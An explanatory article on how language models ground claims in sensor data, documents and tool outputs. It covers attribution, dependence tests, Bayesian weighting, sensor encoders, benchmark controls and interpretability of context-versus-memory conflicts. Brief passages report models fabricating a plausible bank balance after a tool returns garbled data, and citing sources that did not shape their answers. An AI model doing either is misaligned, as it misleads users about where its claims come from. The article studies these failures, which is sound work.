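# How AI models ground their claims in sensor readings, documents and tool outputs

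## What it means for a claim to rest on an input

Grounding is the relation between a claim an AI model makes and the input it had when it made the claim. The input may be a temperature reading, a photograph, a page of a company handbook, the rows a database returned, or what the user just typed. Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI assistant how many boxes of a vaccine are left, and the assistant queries the stock system and replies "fourteen". The pharmacist will assume the number came from the stock system, and it may well have. But the same model can also produce a plausible number that isn't based on any stock figure, and the two replies look alike on the screen.

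Checking the reply means asking whether the stock record supports the number, whether the model gave that number because of the record, and whether the record matches what is on the shelf. Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the other two, because of what a language model does with its input.

### From input to answer

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a network that, given "So long and thanks for", assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and divides the rest among "the", "your" and "that". The model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Other languages often need more tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 in a German title of 12 words.

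When a user types a question into a chat window, software joins it to the developer's standing instructions and any earlier conversation. It splits this string into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The network processes the vectors through its layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, appends it to the string and runs the network again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The string that the network processes on each pass is its context. It includes whatever the model has written so far and can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

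A good model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* gives a high probability to "Charles" and then "Darwin", even with no book or web page in its context. It can do this because of pretraining, in which developers have the network guess the next token across billions of tokens of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each wrong guess. A model's learned prior, which researchers also call parametric knowledge, is what it would answer from training alone. A document in the context affects only the values the network computes while producing its answer. It doesn't change the weights, and nothing of it remains in the network once the conversation ends.

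The context and what the model learned in training both affect a single set of probabilities. When the model outputs "Darwin", no one can tell from the word alone whether it came from an encyclopedia page in the context or from training. Much of the difficulty in studying grounding comes from this.

When a model uses a tool, another program runs it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how a developer's application sends the model a question with a list of available tools and the arguments each one takes. The model replies with a structured request, for instance to read the temperature in store B. The application runs the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then either requests another tool or answers. "The model never runs anything on its own", Anthropic writes, and it receives only a description of the tool and the data that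 came back, never the tool's code.

The tool's output is therefore more text in the context. It can affect what the model does next. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a run in which a model searches Wikipedia for "Front Row", gets back only a list of similar titles, and searches again for "Front Row (software)". Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works on the same principle, with a program that fetches documents and places them in the context before the model answers. In both cases, the model has access only to the text, not to the thing it describes, so if a broken thermometer returns the same characters as a working one, the model can't tell them apart from the reading alone.

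### Support

Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually mean something else by "grounding". Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols come to have meaning. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would go from one string of characters to the next without ever reaching a meaning. Harnad argued that any meaning in a machine that only manipulates symbols is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". People still disagree about whether language models escape this problem. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, holds that ChatGPT lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding that would connect its words to things. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such models circumvent the problem without solving it, while *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that the problem is solvable for them,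 even without a camera or a body. The pharmacist can check whether the model's "fourteen" agrees with the stock record without settling what "fourteen" means inside the model.

Agreement with the record is support: a claim has support when it follows from what the input contains, whatever led the model to make it. The criterion goes back to Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, who called it "attributable to identified sources". Stripped of notation, their definition sets four conditions for a sentence *s*:

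1. The system supplies, along with *s*, some identified part *P* of a body of sources, such as a paragraph or a table.
2. A reader can tell what *s* means in its conversation.
3. Written out in full, *s* is a statement that stands on its own once the reader knows the date.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*."

The running example is a chat about George Harrison's first solo album, in which the system outputs "he was 25 years old". In full, the claim is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source paragraph gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release in November 1968, but not his age. The claim still has support, because a hearer who does the subtraction will accept "according to this paragraph, he was 25".

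Some inference is therefore allowed, and how much is a matter of judgement. In a harder case from Rashkin and colleagues, a source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that every figure refers to the theatrical edition. The phrase "with a chosen level of confidence" leaves room for such cases, and methods for scoring support differ partly in how they handle them. The guidelines are strict about distortion. Annotators mark a claim as not fully attributable if it changes even a slight detail or misleads by leaving out context.

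The definition does not cover whether the source is true or how the system produced the sentence. Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and leave its truth to separate measures of source quality. A system could write its answer from memory, search afterwards for a paragraph that agrees, and still satisfy all four conditions.

### Dependence and validity

A claim depends on an input if the model would have claimed something different had the relevant part of the input been different. Suppose a traveller uploads a guidebook to Portugal and asks for the capital. The model answers "Lisbon", which the guidebook fully supports, but it would have given the same answer without that page. The lack of dependence is harmless here. It becomes harmful if the traveller asks for this year's ferry times and the model answers from an old timetable in its training data, because the answer will still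 look as if it came from the guidebook. Claims with citations can also lack dependence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses "post-rationalization" for citing a source that merely agrees with what the model would have written anyway, and reports that up to 57% of citations lacked genuine reliance on the cited document.

A claim can also depend on an input that does not support it. If a model is asked about Monday's trains but reads the Sunday column of a railway timetable, editing that column will change its answer. The answer therefore depends on the timetable, even though it is wrong according to the Monday column.

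A model can also faithfully report a false reading. Suppose a bathroom scale runs three kilograms heavy and shows 73 for a person who weighs 70. Given a photograph of the display, the model reports 73. The display supports the claim, and a different display would have produced a different claim. The failure is in the validity of the input, meaning whether the input is correct about the world and usable for the question.

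Whether data is usable depends on the question. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) defines usability as a function V_q(z), which equals 1 when the returned data *z* is valid and usable for the question *q* and 0 otherwise. A perfect record of yesterday's temperature scores 1 for a question about yesterday and 0 for a question about now. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an account balance, and the banking tool returns a success message in which the balance reads "#Zx!!". If the model replies "The current balance is #Zx!!", its claim is supported by the input and depends on it, but the input is unusable. If it replies "$4,182.30", it has fabricated a balance by stating, without warning, a value that the input does not contain. The right reply is that the service returned something unreadable.

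Garbled characters are visibly wrong, but the scale's "73" looks normal even though it is three kilograms too low. Reading the display more carefully would not reveal the error. Finding this kind of error requires separate evidence, such as a second scale or a record of last week's weight.

### Putting a number on dependence

Because dependence is a claim about what would have happened, a researcher can test it by changing the input and running the model again. Write *q* for the question, *x* for the input the model received, *x′* for a changed input and *a* for a possible answer. The comparison is between

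P(a | q, x) and P(a | q, x′),

the probabilities the model gives to each answer in the two cases. A common way to turn the comparison into a single number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σₐ P(a | q, x) · log [ P(a | q, x) / P(a | q, x′) ]

D is calculated by taking the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is with the original input than with the changed one, then averaging these logarithms, weighted by the original probabilities. D is zero exactly when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model must say whether a refrigerated store is too warm, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 when the thermometer reads 9°C and 0.05 when it reads 3°C. With base-2 logarithms, D is about 3.8 bits. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 at either temperature, D is zero, and its answer does not depend on which of the two readings it receives.

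A blank *x′* tests whether having an input makes any difference, while a different but equally ordinary *x′* tests whether the input's content does. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) uses the second kind of test for models that answer questions about images. It defines a model's grounding as the average divergence between its answers to a question with one image and with another image drawn for the same question. That average is zero if and only if the image never affects the answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's answers given one context with its answers averaged over many contexts, and calls the divergence that context's persuasion score.

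The persuasion score averaged over all contexts is called the conditional mutual information. It measures how much, on average, learning the input reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the question. If the two thermometer readings above are equally common, a person who knows only the question has one bit of uncertainty, because the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". Learning the reading lets that person predict the answer with 95% confidence, which leaves about 0.29 bits. The conditional mutual information is the difference, about 0.71 bits.

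Du and colleagues apply this measure to a model's own answers and call it susceptibility. They expected it to be low where the learned prior is strong. For example, if a prompt says that Harry hugged Voldemort and asks how friendly the two are, a great deal of the model's training text suggests that they are not friendly. The model has little information besides the prompt when the same question is about Susie and Alia. In one open model that they examined closely, susceptibility was lower for familiar names, as expected.

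Ahmed and colleagues apply the measure to the correct answers in a dataset, where it describes how much the questions depend on the image. A photograph is barely needed to say what colour a ripe banana is, but is nearly essential for counting the people waiting at a bus stop. Across ten domains, including chest radiographs and scene text, they found that access to the image raised accuracy by between 0.012 and 0.773. These differences in accuracy do not measure the mutual information itself, but they show that in some domains a model could ignore every image and score almost as well.

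### How far a reading should move a belief

Depending more on an input is not always better, because the input can be wrong. Bayes' rule is the usual standard for how far evidence should shift a belief. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) calls it the normatively correct solution for reasoning about hidden facts from a few observations.

Take a cold store with an alarm. At any given check the probability that the store is too warm is 0.10. The alarm sounds in 95% of the warm cases, and it also sounds, falsely, in 10% of the normal ones. Now it is sounding. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm:

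P(warm | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.185 ≈ 0.51

When the alarm sounds, the probability that the store is too warm is about 51%, not 95%. In a thousand checks, the store is too warm a hundred times, and the alarm sounds in 95 of them. The temperature is normal the other nine hundred times, and the alarm sounds in 90 of those. So 95 of the 185 alarms are real.

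A model that ignored the alarm would keep the probability that the store is too warm at 0.10, even when an alarm had raised it to about one half. A model that always repeated the alarm would report that the store is too warm 185 times in a thousand checks and be wrong in 90 of those reports. If one counts only right and wrong verdicts, the two policies perform almost equally well over the thousand checks, since always answering "normal" makes 100 mistakes and always repeating the alarm makes 95. Neither policy reflects that an alarm here justifies sending someone to look but not emptying the store. The absence of an alarm is far more conclusive, because it lowers the probability that the store is too warm to about 0.006.

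The right response depends on how often the store is too warm and on what other evidence there is. If the store were too warm in only 5% of checks, the same alarm would bring the probability to 0.33, and "probably a false alarm" would be the better report. If a second alarm with the same error rates also sounded, and its errors were independent of the first one's, the probability would rise from 0.51 to 0.91. It would not rise that much if both alarms were wired to the same faulty probe.

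Evidence of this kind adds up in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false. The cold store starts at −2.20 and the alarm adds 2.25, so the total is +0.05, slightly better than even odds. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) turned this sum into a test for models that read an image and a caption together. It measured each model's log-odds with the image alone, with a false caption and a blank grey image, with neither, and with both. If the two sources err independently, an ideal observer's shift with both should equal the sum of its shifts with each alone, so that image and text each have a weight of 1.

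None of the four small open models they tested reached that. The weights on the image ran from 0.59 to 0.90 and those on the text from 0.61 to 0.78, so each source influenced the models less than it should have, judging by their answers when they had only one source. Two models from the LLaVA family gave more weight to the text, InternVL3 gave more to the image, and Qwen2-VL weighted them almost equally. When a false caption replaced a true one, the models abandoned between 34.8% and 71.4% of their correct answers and adopted the caption's claim. Switching is sometimes reasonable, because an observer who can barely make out the picture should trust a clear caption. The weights are better evidence of poor judgement because they compare each model with what it could make out itself.

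Training a model on correct answers does not by itself teach it to weigh evidence well. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* reports that language models trained to imitate an optimal Bayesian reasoner behaved in a near-Bayesian way, while models trained on the true answers to the same tasks fell short. Unlike a true answer, which records how one case turned out, the Bayesian reasoner's output reflects what the evidence justified at the time.

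Applying the rule also requires numbers that the input may not contain. The calculation of 0.51 used the rates at which the alarm misses a warm store and sounds when the store isn't warm. A tool return that reads "alarm: on" includes neither rate, so unless someone puts them in the context, the model can only use its learned prior about alarms in general.

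## How sensor signals are turned into something a language model can read

A single thermometer reading takes up a few tokens, but many sensors produce data continuously. A watch that measures heart rate once a second takes 86,400 readings a day. Language models process vectors, so developers have to turn those readings into vectors first. They mostly do this by writing the numbers out as text and splitting it into tokens as usual, or by training a second network, an encoder, to turn stretches of the signal into vectors that are placed alongside the vectors for the words.

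### Writing the numbers out as text

Serialisation means writing the sensor readings out as text, which any language model can take as input without a new network. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about people's smartwatch records. Each day had one line in the prompt, with the date followed by "Steps=6120.0, RHR=61.0" and so on, where RHR is the resting heart rate. The exact values stay in the context, so a person can compare them with the answer.

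Sensor readings written out as text take up many tokens. At three tokens per reading, a day of heart rate at one reading a second takes about 260,000 tokens. *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) reports that a day of minute-by-minute data from all of a watch's sensors takes over 200,000. Its records hold 26 measures for each of 1,440 minutes, or 37,440 values, so each value takes a little over five tokens.

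Developers therefore shorten the signal before writing it out. In *TS-Skill* (2026), a set of test questions about time series, the software reduces any series longer than 256 points to 256 evenly spaced ones. For the day of heart rate, that would leave one reading about every five and a half minutes, and a ten-second spike would have about a 3% chance of being captured. Developers can also average the signal. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* that daily or weekly summaries cope better with missing data but weaken short-lived events. The WearableQA records have one value per measure per day, so no model could find a ten-second event in them.

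Serialisation also obscures how the numbers relate in size. The tokens for "99" and "100" don't show that the two values are adjacent, so the network must have learned this from text. Some models also perform poorly on long runs of digits. *OpenTSLM* (2025) reports that when several language models were given serialised signals, most repeated the input or started to count instead of producing a valid answer.

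Changing the text format made little difference when Lee and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on WearableQA. Its accuracy stayed between 49.9% and 51.5% across four formats, but fell to 36.6% or less when the data was drawn as charts. In *OpenTSLM*, however, GPT-4o did better with charts than with text. A likely reason is that many WearableQA questions require calculation from exact values, while recognising an activity such as walking depends more on the shape of the signal.

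### Cutting the signal into patches

The second route is easiest to follow in one system. Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2025), in *LENS*, built a model that takes four hours of phone and watch data and describes a person's symptoms of depression and anxiety. It handles each stream, such as heart rate or steps, as follows:

1. The software subtracts the stream's mean from each reading and divides by its standard deviation. This puts all streams on one scale, but it also makes a pulse swinging between 60 and 80 look the same as one swinging between 110 and 130. So the software writes the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum into the prompt as ordinary text.
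2. It cuts the stream into patches of eight readings.
3. It attaches 16 numbers to each reading to encode its position, so that a patch becomes a list of 8 × 17 = 136 numbers.
4. A small network of five layers turns those 136 numbers into a vector of 5,120 numbers, the same length as the language model's word vectors.
5. The software inserts these vectors among the word vectors, at the places the prompt reserves for them.

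A projection layer makes the encoded sensor vectors the same length as the word vectors, and the language model then processes the whole sequence together. LENS uses one network for both encoding and projection, while other systems separate the two steps. Images are processed in a similar way. An image encoder cuts a picture into small squares and turns each into a vector, and Zhang and colleagues adapted their sensor encoder from this kind of image encoder.

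Patches take up much less space than readings written out as text. With 60 readings to a patch, the day of heart rate readings becomes 1,440 vectors instead of about 260,000 tokens. In LENS, the average prompt took up about 930 positions in the context, compared with 15,800 when the same signals were written out.

Nobody can tell by looking at a vector which details of the signal it preserves. Suppose an encoder keeps only the mean of each one-minute patch. If a person's pulse is 70 beats per minute and jumps to 130 for ten seconds, the mean for that minute is (50 × 70 + 10 × 130) / 60 = 80. The rise of 60 has shrunk to 10, and the model can't tell that minute from one with a steady pulse of 80.

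Real encoders can keep more than a mean, and a vector of 5,120 numbers has ample room for eight readings. What they keep depends on their training. Zhang and colleagues trained SensorLM on 59.7 million hours of data from over 103,000 people, pairing each day with software-generated captions. Some captions gave statistics such as the mean and maximum, some described trends and spikes, and some named events, such as a bike ride from minute 550 to minute 561. Part of the training was to match each day's data to its own caption among many others. The main experiments used the captions about trends and events and left out the statistics. Training like that rewards an encoder much more for distinguishing a bike ride from a walk than for preserving whether the pulse peaked at 148 or 151.

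Some designs fall in between. *Chain-of-thought Reviewing and Correction for Time Series Question Answering* (2025) contrasts ChatTS, which inserts continuous vectors much as LENS does, with ChatTime, which sorts values into bins and gives the language model a new token for each bin. Rounding to the nearest bin limits ChatTime's precision.

### Comparing the routes in LENS

Xu and colleagues compared the two routes directly by removing the encoder from LENS, writing the sensor streams out as text, and training the same language model on the same pairs of sensor data and descriptions. On questions about single symptoms, the ROUGE-L score fell from 0.603 to 0.172.

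ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. Identical texts score 1. If the reference is "The user often felt tired" and the model writes "The user never felt tired", four of the five words match in order, so the answer scores 0.8 even though it gets the symptom wrong.

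The fall to 0.172 therefore shows a large change in wording and may overstate the change in content. Xu and colleagues also had a second language model grade how well the answers matched the severity of each symptom, with partial credit for near misses. They don't report this grade for the trained text version on single-symptom questions. A text version without the extra training had a ROUGE-L of only 0.142 on those questions, but its severity score was 0.665, not far below LENS's 0.732. On summaries covering all the symptoms, the trained text version scored 0.583 for severity, close to LENS's 0.601.

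In a more direct test of whether LENS's summaries depend on the sensor data, Xu and colleagues shuffled the sensor streams so that LENS wrote its summaries from other participants' data. ROUGE-L barely changed, from 0.410 to 0.408, while the severity score fell from 0.601 to 0.480. The sensor data therefore had almost no effect on the wording but some effect on the judgement of severity.

Even so, the severity score with the wrong data was four-fifths of the score with the right data. All the participants had a diagnosis of major depression, and some symptoms varied little between reports. In 91.3% of reports, the participant had no thoughts of self-harm. A model that has learned how common each symptom is in this group can describe a participant fairly well without that person's data.

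### Why a test needs a question-only control

A model can score well on accuracy without using the signal if it can work out answers from the wording of the questions or from general knowledge. Researchers check for this with a question-only control, in which the model gets the same questions without the signal. Only accuracy above the control's score can count as evidence that the signal helped.

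WearableQA has 4,084 questions about 200 people. Each question has ten possible answers, so guessing gives 10%. Lee and colleagues tested 14 models, with scores ranging from 19.6% for Llama 3.2 3B to 72.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.2%, but only 17.3% when they withheld the wearable time series and left in the person's age, sex, blood results and reference figures from other people. Most of its accuracy clearly came from the series. The exact size of the drop is less certain because the scoring counts an empty or unreadable response as wrong, so a model that gave no answer without the data would lose points it might have won by guessing.

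The drop also varied by kind of question. Without wearable data, Claude's score on questions about a recent window of days fell from 58.1% to 13.7%, close to chance. On questions that need a longer history, such as spotting values unusual for the person wearing the device, it fell from 75.9% to 42.6%, which is still more than half of its original score.

Such shortcuts are easy to build in by accident. An early version of WearableQA often asked which two measures were most closely related, and the answer was frequently steps and active calories. Models could answer many of these questions from prior knowledge, so Lee and colleagues changed how they generated them. They then tested models on two groups of pairs with equally strong relationships. The first group contained pairs that are related almost by definition, and the second contained pairs whose relationship a model has to find in the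 data, such as resting heart rate and stress. GPT-5.4 got 63.2% of the first group right and 15.0% of the second, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98.2% and 94.2%. The second group had only 29 questions, but GPT-5.4's 48-point gap is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

For *QuAnTS*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2025) generated 30,000 clips of simulated human movement, each containing four actions, and recorded the positions of 24 joints 20 times a second. The questions are about what the person did, how often and in what order. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the question together with the joint positions written out as text and, as controls, on each alone. The signal-only control checks whether a model can predict the answer from the clips without the question.

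| Type of answer | Question only | Signal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (accuracy) | 64.5% | 49.2% | 62.9% |
| Choice of three (accuracy) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 34.0% |
| Open answer (graded from 0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

The model scored 62.9% on yes-or-no questions with the movement data and 64.5% without it, so picking up something about the movements can't explain its score. Divo and colleagues describe the question-only results as close to guessing and conclude that the questions contain no shortcuts. That is hard to accept for the yes-or-no questions. On a test set of thousands, 64.5% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so something in the wording must hint at the answer.

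The clips did contain the information, and the difficulty was in identifying the actions from coordinates. Given a written description of the actions instead of joint positions, the same kind of model answered 99.1% of the yes-or-no questions and nearly all the three-way choices correctly. In another set-up, Divo and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the actions and gave the action names to a language model, which scored 81.0% on the yes-or-no questions and 88.0% on the three-way choices. ChatTS, which has an encoder, still scored only 51.7% and 30.4%, but it can take only 30 channels and so received just 10 of the 24 joints.

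The open answers don't fit this pattern. For those, the model needed both inputs and did very well with them, so it could use the joint positions even as text. For some reason, training on yes-or-no and three-way answers didn't bring out this ability. The training also ruined the model's ability to handle ordinary language, so it is a poor guide to what a general assistant would do with such data.

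### Tracing an explanation back to the signal

A model can also name the right activity but cite evidence that isn't in the signal. *TRACE-TS* (Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by training a model on explanations tied to particular parts of the recording. The researchers began with an ordinary classifier that recognises activities such as walking from motion sensors, then identified which readings most affected its output, a process called attribution.

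One of their two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input X′, for instance all zeros, and moves gradually to the real input X. Along the way it measures how sensitive the classifier's score C is to each reading:

A = (X − X′) · ∫₀¹ [∂C(X′ + α(X − X′)) / ∂X] dα

The attributions add up to the total change in the score. For example, if the score were the product of two readings, 3 and 2, and the baseline were zero for both, each reading would be assigned 3 of the 6 points. The other method, SHAP, estimates how much the score changes on average when a reading is added to different combinations of the others. Rastogi and colleagues multiplied the two results and took the square root, so a stretch of signal ranks high only if it scores well under both methods. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, combine to 0.3.

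A large language model then turned the top-ranked stretches into a chain of reasoning. A regular rise and fall in arm acceleration might support "rhythmic arm swings", which in turn supports "walking". A smaller language model then learned to produce both the activity and the chain from sensor vectors. In use, this smaller model runs without the classifier or the attribution. The attribution therefore shows what the classifier relied on, but not whether the smaller model's own answer rests on the evidence it cites.

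In the ablations, removing attribution from the training data lowered the model's average accuracy over seven datasets only from 84.4% to 80.7%, while its score for citing the same observations as the reference explanations fell from 21.5 to 0. The citation score favours the full system, because the references came from attribution, and it gives no credit for an observation from a different sensor channel. But five people who compared explanations without knowing their origin also preferred the attribution-based ones in 82.4% of judgements. The full system's 21.5 is still low, although several observations can reasonably support the same activity.

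Scores based on wording miss most errors in the evidence an explanation cites. Rastogi and colleagues replaced the sensor channels and evidence links in the reference explanations with wrong ones. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, fell only from 95.6 to 95.2, while their own measure of agreement on the overall conclusion, which takes the evidence into account, fell from 76.1 to 4.1.

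### Letting the model write code

Much of the difficulty with long signals is arithmetic, which a language model can hand to a program. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) distinguishes a direct set-up, where the model answers from numbers written out as text, from one where it writes Python code to analyse the signal. Each run of the code is a tool call, and the model can make several before it answers. In a hybrid set-up, the model writes code and also receives the numbers as text.

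GPT-5.4's score on WearableQA rose from 51.2% to 71.3% when it was given Python in addition to the usual written-out records, a much larger gain than any change of text format had produced. Nearly all the gain came on questions that require calculation, where the score rose from 45.0% to 72.9%. On questions of medical interpretation, it rose from 63.5% to 68.1%.

Tools don't help every model, though. *AskWearables* (2026) compared nine models on personal wearable data. The models averaged 83% accuracy when given the raw records and 82% when they could use tools freely, but with tools, individual models ranged from 44% to 99%. When software computed the relevant figures and supplied only what the question needed, the average was 97% and the weakest model reached 92%. *BALMS* (2026) also reports long delays as agents write, run and debug code.

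The intermediate step can be a description in words instead. In *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model summarises several days of behavioural data in plain language, then predicts a person's anxiety or depression from the summary alone. On groups of people absent from the training data, its average error on depression was 27.4% to 57.6% lower than that of other language-model methods. Because the model no longer has the numbers, its prediction has to depend on the summary, but it also can't use anything the summary leaves out.

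Code has a similar weakness. If someone sleeps seven hours every night but doesn't wear their watch one night, the record may show zero hours for that night. A program that averages the week then returns six hours. The model reports the program's result correctly, but the person actually averaged seven.

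## How the network chooses between what it reads and what it remembers

To tell whether a model's answer came from the context or from what it learned in training, researchers make the two disagree. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and asked for the capital of Poland. A model that answers "London" has used the prompt, and one that answers "Warsaw" has used its training.

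Following the context is wrong here, but it can be right in other cases. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of Argentina's footballers, who were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match should follow a document that reports the result. The same conflict arises with images and false tool returns, but researchers have traced it most closely in text.

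### Two routes into one sum

At every position in the text, the network keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that it updates layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the vector. The feed-forward networks seem to hold much of what a model has learned about the world.

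The network usually produces the context answer by copying it. When a text begins to repeat itself, some attention heads, known as induction heads, give most of their weight to the word that followed the earlier occurrence and copy it. If the text contains "The capital of Poland is London" and later repeats "The capital of Poland is", these heads copy "London".

The remembered answer takes another route, which starts when the network processes the word "Poland". Feed-forward layers add facts associated with Poland to the state at that position, and heads in later layers carry the relevant ones to the end of the prompt. Some heads also supply facts themselves. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that carry a country's name to the final position, one of which also converts the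 country into its capital as it does so.

Both routes end in the same vector. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, write the update at layer *l* as

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ,

where *a* is what the attention heads add and *m* is what the feed-forward network adds. After the last layer, the network multiplies the state by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score, or logit. The outcome of the conflict then comes down to one number:

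Δ = score(London) − score(Warsaw)

London is e^Δ times as likely as Warsaw. Because the state is a sum, Δ is also a sum, to which each head and feed-forward network contributes a positive or negative amount. (In practice, a final rescaling of the vector complicates this slightly.) Suppose the copying heads contribute +4 and the components that recall facts about Poland contribute −3. Then Δ is +1, and London is about 2.7 times as likely as Warsaw. If the copying heads contributed only +2, Δ would be −1 and Warsaw would be about 2.7 times as likely as London, so a moderate change inside the network can change which answer is more likely.

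### Three ways of looking inside

The logit lens shows how Δ develops from layer to layer. A researcher

1. runs the prompt about Poland and London and saves the state at the final position after every layer,
2. multiplies each saved state by the matrix that the network normally applies only at the end, and
3. reads off the scores for "London" and "Warsaw" at each layer.

Fouilhé and colleagues did this for 31 open models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. In every model family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Earlier layers may still contribute by holding the fact in a form that the lens misses because the final matrix can't decode it. A readable answer also doesn't prove that later layers use it. Applying the same multiplication to a single head's output gives that head's direct contribution to Δ, with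 the same limits.

Ablation tests whether a head has a causal effect on the answer. A researcher runs the prompt normally, runs it again with one head's output set to zero or to its average, and compares the two values of Δ. If Δ falls from +1 to −2, the head was adding 3 to London's lead in that prompt. But ablation puts the network in a state that did not occur in training, so a large effect may just result from that disruption. A small effect may mean that other heads compensated.

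Repeating an ablation on a task where the heads shouldn't matter tests whether it damages the model generally. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, switched off each of the 336 heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn and identified the eight that most affected conflicts between context and memory. Removing those eight lowered the score difference by 6.76 on average and reversed its sign in 84.3% of cases. On a matched task of plain recall, it lowered the difference by 0.35 and reversed its sign in 0.8% of cases, so general damage is unlikely to explain the effect on conflicts.

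Activation patching replaces a state instead of removing it, so it needs two runs. The researcher first runs a prompt with a true statement ("The capital of Poland is Warsaw") and saves the output of one head or layer. The researcher then runs the London prompt, inserts the saved output at the same place and lets the network recompute everything after it. If the answer changes to "Warsaw", the inserted output was enough to cause the change.

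The inserted state also carries whatever else differs between the two prompts. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) had this problem in *Where Knowledge Collides*, where they trained models on contradictory facts about the same person to create a conflict within the model's memory. A donor prompt about another person brought in that person's details. So they took the donor states from a second copy of the model, trained without the contradictions, and ran both copies on the same prompt. In GPT-2 XL, inserting the output of one late attention layer this way changed 21.4% of answers about invented people, but only 9.4% of answers about real people and things.

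### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues looked for individual heads that determine which answer the model gives, among the 384 in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They calculated how much each head contributed to the score difference between the two capitals on 200 examples. They found one "memory head" that consistently raised the score of the remembered capital and one "in-context head" that raised the score of the capital in the prompt. They then multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7 and tested the model on all 62,992 pairings of a country with a wrong capital. Answers from the context rose from 26% to 86.2%, and remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%.

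Because the multiplier was negative, the head made Warsaw less likely instead of just having no effect. Getting the model to favor the remembered answer was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised remembered answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention heads may not be enough, because feed-forward layers also supply facts.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) later mapped memory heads and context heads in larger models, up to the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. But the labels were too broad even in the original experiment, where the memory head supplied knowledge of places rather than memory in general. Its weights mostly promoted geographical words. On questions about other subjects, such as which company developed a product, turning it down made both kinds of answer rarer and produced more invalid ones.

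Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tried a more targeted change. They used prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and multiplied the attention that a few heads gave to "Google". These heads lower the score of the word they attend to, so the number of correct answers rose. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*. Without intervention, the model gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the attention by ten raised this to 5,274, but multiplying it by a hundred reduced it to 70, as the output broke down.

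These heads suppress copying from the prompt, whether or not the copied statement is true. Campregher and colleagues tested this by putting true statements in the prompt and multiplying the heads' attention by ten. The share of correct answers fell below 70% in both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should not have reduced accuracy.

They also found that in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the correct answer, as in "Apple A5 is developed by". With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 answered 71% of these correctly, but only 23% of the rest. Much of the apparent recall was therefore copying from another part of the prompt.

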